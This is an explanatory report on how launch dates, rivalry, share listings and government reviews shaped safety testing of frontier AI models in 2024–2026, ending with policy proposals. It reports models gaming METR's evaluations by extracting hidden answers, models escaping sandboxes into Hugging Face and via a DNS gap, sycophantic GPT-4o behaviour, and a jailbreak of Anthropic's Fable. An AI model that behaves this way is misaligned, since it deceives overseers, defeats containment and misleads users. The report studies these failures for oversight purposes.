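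These reports cover individual launches and include no statistical test of whether AI releases cluster around rivals' events. Such a test would be harder than the studies of the FDA's deadlines, because AI companies do not usually announce when a model would have been ready without the event. Companies also react to each other. Two releases in the same week could mean that one company hurried, the other waited, or both finished similar work at about the same time.

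### What is known about harm

GPT-4o launched before its safety tests were entirely finished or verified, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe. A source said an OpenAI researcher later found that the model seemed to exceed the company's limit for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or get them to act. A "high" rating would have barred the release under OpenAI's rules. The company replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and that the correct rating was "medium".

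If the researcher was right, a longer test might have stopped the launch. OpenAI also pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. This is reasonable evidence against a catastrophe but weak evidence about persuasion, because people would rarely report it as an accident if a chatbot talked them into a false belief.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025 and now handles it through usage rules and misuse monitoring. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), one outside safety researcher said that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release anyway.

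The most serious allegations are in lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, claim that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch up to May 13 to beat Google, and that this cut months of planned safety evaluation to seven days, according to PPC Land. Their suit also alleges that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming, Tech Policy Press reported. Lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project have linked the short testing to other deaths and to delusions, and the group's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also alleges that Altman rushed the model out.

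The claim that OpenAI rushed the tests has some support outside the lawsuits. The claim that the rush led to the deaths is much weaker. The tests that OpenAI squeezed into a week looked for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, while the plaintiffs blame the deaths on a chatbot that flattered vulnerable people and made them dependent on it. A year after the launch, OpenAI admitted that its release process still had no specific test for flattery. Another month of its existing tests would therefore probably not have revealed the problem, although red-teamers might have noticed it if they had spent the month having long personal conversations with the model.

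The Raine family's lawyers argue that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated questions, although the danger was greatest in long exchanges. That would be a fault in the choice of tests, whatever the launch date. OpenAI also made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year, so people who used it in 2025 were using a different version from the one the company had tested in May 2024.

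### From months to days

After the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would allow more time for testing in future. It released a preview of its next major model, o1, on September 12, 2024. METR had access to the preview for six days and to the smaller o1-mini for twelve, and could not confidently set an upper limit on the models' capabilities.

A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman wanted to release o1 quickly, largely to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead while it was trying to raise as much as $7 billion. No rival's conference seems to have set the date. Many of Murati's teams thought the model was not ready, but their superiors overruled them. Staff were still refining its answers after the release, a step they normally finish beforehand. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, said the release had demonstrated rigorous evaluation.

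In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside (*OpenAI used to test its AI models for months*, 2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but sometimes less than a week for newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," a current tester said.

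One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. This is the most worrying detail in the report, since a week of testing would have missed them. But GPT-4 is an unusual comparison, because its testers were still working out how to test such a model, while later testers could start with known dangers and ready-made tests.

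OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI published a few days later, describes a growing set of automated tests that can keep up with more frequent releases, along with slower expert reviews to check that those tests measure the right things.

Automation can fit a lot of testing into a few days. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in 2026, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100, a type of AI chip, to search for universal jailbreaks. These are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards across many kinds of requests. The search would take about 80 years on one chip but less than three days on 10,000. The number of days before a launch is therefore a poor measure of how much testing a company has done.

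But an automated test can only look for a problem that somebody has already thought to measure. GPT-4's testers presumably needed two months because they did not know what to look for. Faster computers help much less with finding unforeseen problems, which depends on people noticing something odd, thinking of an explanation and designing a new test. A team under pressure can also skip this work most easily, because nobody has yet written it into the plan.

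### How long outside testers get

Most companies do not say how long outside testers had access to a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the periods that companies and testers have disclosed. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain mistakes. The table gives the main entries. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes the others, and SecureBio is an organization that tests for biological risks.

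| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | UK institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week each |
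| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | US center | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | US center | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The big drop in testing time came between GPT-4 and the models of 2024. METR's time with OpenAI's models then rose from about a week in early 2025 to three weeks for GPT-5 that summer, after the Financial Times report, so the decline was not steady. The shortest period in the table is for a model from Anthropic, a company with a reputation for caution.

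All of these periods, except possibly GPT-5's, are shorter than 20 working days, the minimum appropriate for most such tests under the EU's code of practice for AI companies. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before the release, although its active work took three.

Testers have said they needed longer. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 only a week before the model's release. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had tested o3 in "a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model take actions and use tools. It expected more effort to bring out better performance. Hurried tests like this tend to make a model look less capable, and so safer, than it is.

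Apollo Research's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of lost evidence. Apollo received a first checkpoint on January 24, 2026, and a second two days later. It concluded that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this in the system card, but it released the model on February 5 without the assessment.

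A company also needs time to act on the results. METR finished testing o1-preview on September 9, 2024, three days before the launch. The UK institute began eight days of testing Claude Opus 4.5 on November 13, 2025, and finished three or four days before Anthropic released the model. An alarming result could still have stopped either release, but there would have been hardly any time to investigate a puzzling one.

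More time would not always solve a tester's problem. METR (2026) had unusually deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final checkpoint, the model's unedited reasoning and answers to questions about OpenAI's internal practices. It tried to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working hours, that a model completes in half of its attempts. But the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. When METR discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

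METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors based partly on other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI. Longer access to the same model would have helped only if METR could have used the time to write tasks that were harder to cheat on. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR said it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

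### Safety reports that come late

A system card lets outsiders see which tests a company finished before a release, if it is published in time. The GPT-4o card describes red-teaming that continued until late June 2024, so OpenAI must have published it more than five weeks after the launch. Some of the late work may have concerned features that the company had held back. OpenAI says the red-teamers examined risks from speech, for example. Even so, readers in May could not check what the tests compressed into one week had found.

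In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time). Goldman and Kahn reported that other companies had also failed to publish safety reports or had published them months late. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, saw "an emerging pattern" of companies launching models well before publishing the documentation they had promised.

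A launch date puts pressure on both the tests and the report on them. If the company can postpone the report without postponing the launch, employees who are short of time will leave it until afterwards. Outsiders then cannot tell whether the tests were also incomplete at launch or staff had finished them and only the write-up was late.

### If a rival releases first

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its own safety requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A rival's launch could therefore affect which safeguards OpenAI requires, as well as how much time its testers get.

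The company set four conditions. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Finally, it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

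The clause has some justification, because withholding a dangerous model does less good when people can already get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. In the invented example at the start, another week of checks prevented 5 units of harm and had drawbacks worth 3, so the reviewer kept checking. If a rival's product is already on the market and will do four-fifths of that harm anyway, the week prevents only 1 unit, and the reviewer should stop.

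But OpenAI would estimate that fraction itself, just when it was losing customers to the rival. A second dangerous model can also add to the harm by reaching more people or being easier to misuse. And if several companies adopt such a clause, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats from advanced AI, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signaling that nothing it says about safety is "carved in stone".

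The conditions make the clause awkward to use quickly. Confirming that a rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected takes time, and a public announcement would invite criticism. A company that wanted to respond to a rival within days could more easily shorten its tests, which requires no announcement.

The framework was still the foundation of OpenAI's safety policy in May 2026, according to OpenAI (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began rewriting the framework that August, after a model called Astra came close to the critical threshold for hacking ability.

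### A bad update without a deadline

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, realized by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

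Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on those results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's account mentions no launch event, rival or deadline, though the company would have had little reason to disclose one. It was updating the model about every ten weeks, so a general pressure to keep releasing may have contributed, as NASA's flight rate did before the Challenger accident. But there is no sign that a particular date forced the decision, and a later date would not obviously have changed it, because another week of the same tests would have produced similarly good scores.

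Like Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch, the testers had doubts but no measurements to support them, while the people who wanted to go ahead had plenty of data. OpenAI has since promised to let such judgments about a model's behavior block a launch, even when the metrics look good.

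## AI releases, share listings and government reviews in 2026

OpenAI's safety staff reportedly asked for more time to test GPT-4o in 2024, but the company did not change the launch date. In 2026 it staggered a model release, paused some of its training and put off selling shares to the public, and each time OpenAI or the government gave safety or security as a reason. The order of events is fairly clear, but it is harder to tell how much of each delay safety explains, because OpenAI had other reasons for at least one of them.

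### Two extra weeks for GPT-5.6

President Trump's June 2, 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, says developers can choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. It covers models whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones do.

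Trump had abandoned a draft in May that allowed up to 90 days for government testing, Tom's Hardware reported. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, suggests that developers consider leaving room for the 30 days in their release schedules. The order sets a maximum testing period but no minimum, so a company can plan for when testing will end, but the government's testers have no guaranteed time.

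The Commerce Department also took compulsory action that month, banning foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that got Fable to identify software flaws and, once, to demonstrate code that exploited them, according to Techopedia. Anthropic could not enforce the ban in real time, so it withdrew both models worldwide. It disputed the severity of the problem and said researchers could get the same behavior from other companies' models and one of its own older ones.

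Fable returned on July 1 with a retrained classifier, a program that screens for misuse. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation confirmed that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of attempts. If 1% got through and each attempt was independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But the center had at least checked the repair against the specific fault it was meant to fix.

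The public knows much less about the review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to give the model only to a few approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said the government stepped in because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

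OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month by then. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. About 20 companies got access on June 26. Sam Altman had told staff that he hoped for a wider release "a couple of weeks later", according to a memo quoted in Riley's *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO* (2026).

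The center then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the limited preview began.

Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" during the talks but gave no details (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). The model's strengths in coding, biology and cybersecurity had drawn the government's attention (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*). *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, the model found bugs in Chromium and Firefox and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. It also says that outside experts would keep looking for weaknesses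 throughout the preview.

A White House official denied that the government had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when to release their models. That is formally correct, because the June order rules out mandatory licensing. But the Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic's models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. OpenAI called the preview the "strongest path to broader availability" but said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

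The request therefore moved a commercial release date by about two weeks. It is hard to say whether the extra testing made the release safer, because nobody has published the center's findings or OpenAI's changes. The testing ended almost exactly on the date Altman had hoped for before it began. He may have known how long the tests would take, or the testers may have worked towards his date.

OpenAI also said the government supported a wide launch unless the extra testing raised concerns. The burden was therefore on the testers to find a reason to stop the release, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove the shuttle was not ready. OpenAI had little wish to wait, since Meta and SpaceXAI both released updated models in the week of the launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

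### Pauses in training

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed in new ways that the company's tests before deployment had not caught. A limited number of staff had been using the model, and OpenAI paused their access. The same month, the company disclosed that models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

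By August 10 OpenAI had paused some of its work on Astra, its next major model, but said it would eventually release the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026).

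OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reported that the company also wanted its training to meet new standards for alignment, security and monitoring. Altman said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes acted against their intended goals.

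OpenAI also had to worry about losing staff, as its heads of safety systems and ethics had both recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort and said even more researchers would have left without it. The researchers were threatening to leave over safety, so even if OpenAI paused partly to keep them, that motive hardly competes with safety as an explanation.

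Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The two companies may have differed less than this suggests. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training after reviewing its own models' break-ins during tests.

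OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on September 20. An AI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web without reaching the live internet. It found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, and used that gap to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it three minutes later.

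OpenAI stopped that training run and later halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

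These conditions worked somewhat like the FDA's data threshold for COVID-19 vaccines. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had argued in August that companies need "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay. But OpenAI judged for itself when it had met its conditions. Freedman expected market pressure to partly determine how long such efforts lasted.

The pauses left no obvious gap in OpenAI's releases. GPT-5.6 came out on July 9, and by September 10 GPT-6 Astra was powering a version of ChatGPT for banks, according to *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. Both intervals are about nine weeks. OpenAI might have released the later models sooner without the pauses, but it has not published its originally planned release dates.

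The September pause may have a larger effect on models still in training. OpenAI said it would not restart the interrupted run and would begin a new one with more measures to keep the model on task, which could easily take longer than the pause. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running throughout, so the company could keep selling its existing products. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* expected the August changes to lengthen release cycles and add 20% to the computing needed during development.

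OpenAI has since tightened its controls. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company has also added a review before staff can use a model, which makes sense because in July it found failures that the tests had missed. This review happens when the company may not yet have promised anyone a launch date.

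The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. OpenAI's existing safety case for its training failed in the September incident because it rested on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet.

### Why OpenAI put off its listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June. Sam Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview with Fortune on September 11, saying it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of what was happening with AI safety. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported the interview the next day.

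Altman said there was a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could work together, and that he was "happy to be able to do that as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). He also said that OpenAI must be free to make decisions that do not obviously benefit its shareholders. This is a plausible reason to wait before going public, because a public company's share price falls on the day it announces a delay. OpenAI's private investors also want a return, but they cannot react as quickly or as publicly.

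However, a 2027 listing was already under discussion before Altman gave safety as the reason for waiting. The New York Times reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards delaying until 2027. A top consideration was SpaceX's listing, which raised $85 billion, but the shares jumped and then quickly tumbled. Altman had also reportedly turned down an earlier listing at a lower price because he wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, according to Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*. Before that, Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner. Markets were still unsettled in September, when renewed war with Iran was pushing up oil prices.

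Stan points out that the expected date stayed the same for months while the explanation changed from readiness to valuation to safety, which is good evidence that safety was not the original reason. But the June reports described only a leaning, and when CNBC asked Altman on July 9 whether OpenAI would list that year, he said, "I don't know." The break-in at Hugging Face and the August pause came between that answer and the September interview, and may have settled the question.

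There is less evidence that costs caused the delay. The extra computing for safety will reduce OpenAI's margins, but Friar said on September 8 that the company's annualized revenue had grown by 20% between June and July. A company growing that quickly can hope for a higher price if it waits, so the delay made financial sense even without a safety problem. OpenAI's decision is therefore weak evidence that safety concerns can change a commercial date. The evidence would be much stronger if OpenAI had been ready to complete the listing at the price it wanted and had then postponed it.

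### Anthropic's listing and the November releases

Anthropic disclosed its own confidential filing on the day Trump signed the June order, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). Some of its investors wanted chief executive Dario Amodei to talk less about AI disasters, according to a report by The Information that Axios cited in August. In February, Anthropic had weakened an earlier commitment to pause development.

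Amodei kept up the warnings. On September 12, the day Fortune reported Altman's decision, he wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable. He also promised to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access inside Anthropic.

Anthropic went ahead with its listing, filing publicly on October 26 without giving a price, size or trading date, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Terms Remain Open Ahead of Expected Mid-November Debut* (2026). On November 10 it began its roadshow, the presentations to investors that precede a sale. Anthropic (2026) announced that it would sell about 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion. Existing shareholders were selling another 24 million shares.

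Anthropic's IPO price was due on November 18, according to Euronews' *Anthropic’s IPO price is due today. What should investors know?* (2026). In *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff this week*, CBS News expected trading to start the next day, in one of the largest listings ever.

Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models that month. Anthropic announced its models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. By November 17, the independent tester Artificial Analysis had ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Fable 5.2, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

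A week later, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests had shown they were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

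| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| September 11–12 | Amodei calls for slower development | Altman rules out a listing in 2026 |
| September 20–October 1 | | Pauses training of its most capable models |
| October 26 | Files publicly for its IPO | |
| November 10 | Begins its roadshow | |
| By mid-November | Releases Fable 5.2 | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| November 18–19 | Price and first trading due | |
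| November 24 | Axios reports staff fears about unreleased models | Axios reports staff fears about unreleased models |

These dates do not show that the listing hurried Fable 5.2 or that OpenAI hurried to match it. A company that releases a flagship model every two months will release one in about half of all months, so the timing could be a coincidence. A listing could also either hurry or delay a release, since a strong new model helps to sell shares but a serious accident in the week of the sale could ruin it. Showing that the listing affected the release would take testimony from insiders, as it did with GPT-4o.

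The employees' fears were about unreleased models, so they are not evidence that the November releases were unsafe. If anything, they suggest that both companies were holding back the models their staff trusted least. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might also slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. This is a reasonable point, since the models that broke into Hugging Face in the summer did so during testing, and a later release date would not have prevented it.

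### The White House accord

On September 29, during OpenAI's second pause, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

The White House added two deadlines on December 3. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

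Because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses a date mainly risks embarrassment, and perhaps the anger of an administration that has already forced one company's models off the market. These risks could still be a strong incentive, especially for the parts of the accord that outsiders can check. Anyone can see on January 1 whether a company has named an auditor, but it takes much longer to find out whether the auditor is good.

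The schedule leaves four weeks, including Christmas, between the announcement and the first date. Some of the companies may have started looking in September, but any that did not will have to choose quickly, and up to six will be hiring at once. Few outside organizations have experience testing the most advanced models. Large accounting or security firms without that experience could probably check some internal controls, but they would struggle to judge whether a company's tests of a model were adequate.

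Another problem is that the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. If the auditors are supposed to check compliance with those standards, the companies will choose them, and perhaps agree on what they may examine, before anyone knows exactly what the job involves. A company could solve this by signing a short first contract and renegotiating it in February.

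The year-end rushes in federal purchasing and SEC enforcement give some reason to worry about rushed audits. Just as SEC staff chose simpler cases, a company in a hurry might hire the auditor that asks for the least access. If the company then cited a poor audit as a reason to release a model sooner, that audit could do more harm than having none.

Setting no deadline also has risks. The White House kept the silica proposal for 921 days because nothing forced it to finish. Political infighting delayed the June order on AI testing by weeks. That order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the voluntary review process and a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities. On August 19 Axios reported that the details of the review process were still not public. The agencies may have met the deadline in secret, but companies were already preparing to release models under a process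 that outsiders could not examine.

Hurried oversight is also easier to correct than a hurried approval. A company can replace a weak auditor and the government can revise a poor standard, but a developer cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. A rough first version of oversight in January may therefore be better than a careful one in 2028, if somebody is committed to improving it.

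As of December 5, 2026, neither deadline has passed, and nobody yet knows whether the companies will meet them or whether the oversight will be effective. A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract, so better evidence will be whether the auditors can examine unreleased models and whether the January standards are specific enough for a company to fail them.

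## Ways to protect AI testing from fixed dates

A company might schedule an AI model's launch for day 60 and reserve the last 45 days for testing, so training should end on day 15. If training ends 38 days late, on day 53, and the company keeps its launch date, the testers have 7 days instead of 45.

Suppose this invented model has a serious flaw, and testers need 30 days on average to find it, with the same chance of success each day. Their chance of finding it within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/30), which is about 78% for 45 days and 21% for 7 days. If the company had instead promised to release the model 45 days after testers received the final version, they would still have a 78% chance of finding the flaw, and the model would launch on day 98.

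A week of testing that finds no such flaw is also weak evidence of safety. If the testers initially thought there was a 10% chance of one, seven days without finding it should lower their estimate only to 8.1%, compared with 2.4% after 45 days.

Hiring enough testers to search twice as fast raises the chance of finding a flaw within seven days to only 37%. The company would have to search more than six times as fast to get back to 78%. It could probably run automated tests that fast by renting more computers, but not tests that depend on a few specialists.

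### What current rules require

None of the main rules in the EU, California or New York sets a minimum number of days for testing a model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, explains that the code is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyze their tests. As an example, the code says that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". In the invented case, those four weeks would give a 61% chance of finding the flaw.

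The code gives 20 days only as an example, so a company can argue that its own tests need less time. It also doesn't require those days to be spent testing the final version of the model. The same time standard applies to outside evaluators. A company must use them unless its new model is about as safe as an existing one, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified.

The code is stricter about models already on the market. If a company deliberately changes one in a way that seriously undermines the earlier case for the model's safety, the company must complete a new full assessment before releasing the changed version.

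*California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report by the time they release a new or "substantially modified" model. The National Law Review reports that this requirement is already in force. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and how much outsiders took part. A company could apparently comply after testing for one afternoon, as long as it reported this truthfully and followed its own published safety framework.

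California requires large AI developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, with civil penalties for violations. A company could therefore turn a voluntary promise of 45 days of testing into a legal duty by writing it into its framework. But the company could still shorten the testing window, launch the model and explain the change afterwards, because it has 30 days to publish a change to its framework and the reasons for it.

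New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and borrows California's language on reports, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the report is due before or at release. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says the state office that administers the act can also adopt rules to implement it. The office might therefore be able, without a new law, to ask companies how long they tested.

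| Rule | Minimum testing time | When the safety report is due | After a change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | None, but 20 business days is an example of enough time | By release, though the full report can be 15 business days late | New full assessment before release, if a deliberate change undermines the old one |
| California SB 53 | None | Before or at release | New report if the change is substantial, as the developer defines it |
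| New York RAISE Act | None | Before or at release | New report if the change is substantial |

### A testing window that restarts

A minimum evaluation window is the shortest time allowed between giving testers the final version of a model and releasing it. If training runs late, the company delays the launch instead of shortening the tests. The EU's example is 20 working days. Most outside testers whose access times are public had much less than that, so even the EU's example would be a big change if companies treated it as a minimum.

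No study appears to have compared models released with and without such a window. The best indirect evidence comes from the FDA, where approvals of standard drugs moved two months earlier when the deadline did. Timing rules clearly change when people finish, but this doesn't show that people use extra time well.

The window has to restart when the company changes the model, or the company could hand over an early version and keep training. But a restart can discourage fixes. Suppose the testers find a flaw on day 40 of the window and engineers can fix it in two days. If the fix triggers another 45 days of testing, the company has a strong reason to call the flaw minor and leave it unfixed.

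A more sensible rule would require a full restart after further training and a shorter retest after a narrow repair, such as a new filter on the model's answers. A test in the European Commission's code could be a starting point for deciding which changes are narrow. It lets a company treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if the company foresees no materially different danger, the model scores no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, and no other known difference is likely to increase the risk. But the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users might well have passed this test, since its automated scores looked good.

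Companies could also start the testing window before testers can do useful work, for instance while still limiting how many questions they can send to the model. The window should begin only when testers have the access they need. The code's list is a good guide to this, and includes enough computing power and, where appropriate, the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards.

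A testing window delays every release, but it does not have to make releases less frequent. A company that releases a flagship model every nine weeks can test one model while it trains the next. Users would get as many new models as before, each a few weeks later.

### Thresholds published before testing

An AI company could also set a data threshold like the FDA's two-month rule for COVID-19 vaccines. For example, it might announce that it will release a model only after testers have failed in 3,000 varied attempts to get help with a biological weapon. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for vaccine side effects, that would rule out a success rate above about one in 1,000 for attempts of the same kind, though a determined attacker might make better ones.

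The EU code already requires companies to define measurable levels of risk in advance, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to leave a safety margin. California's law requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. But neither specifies how much testing a company must do before concluding that a model is below a threshold. Hurried tests tend to make a model look less capable than it is, so a company can pass more easily by testing less.

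A threshold rewards efficient testing, since a company with enough computers might complete 3,000 automated attempts in an afternoon. However, it covers only the dangers that somebody thought to count. A window gives people time to notice others, so it would make sense to require both before releasing the model.

The easiest way for a company to cheat is to repeat a test until its model passes. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company makes small adjustments and runs the test ten times, the chance of at least one pass is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), assuming the runs are independent. Companies should therefore have to report their failures along with the pass.

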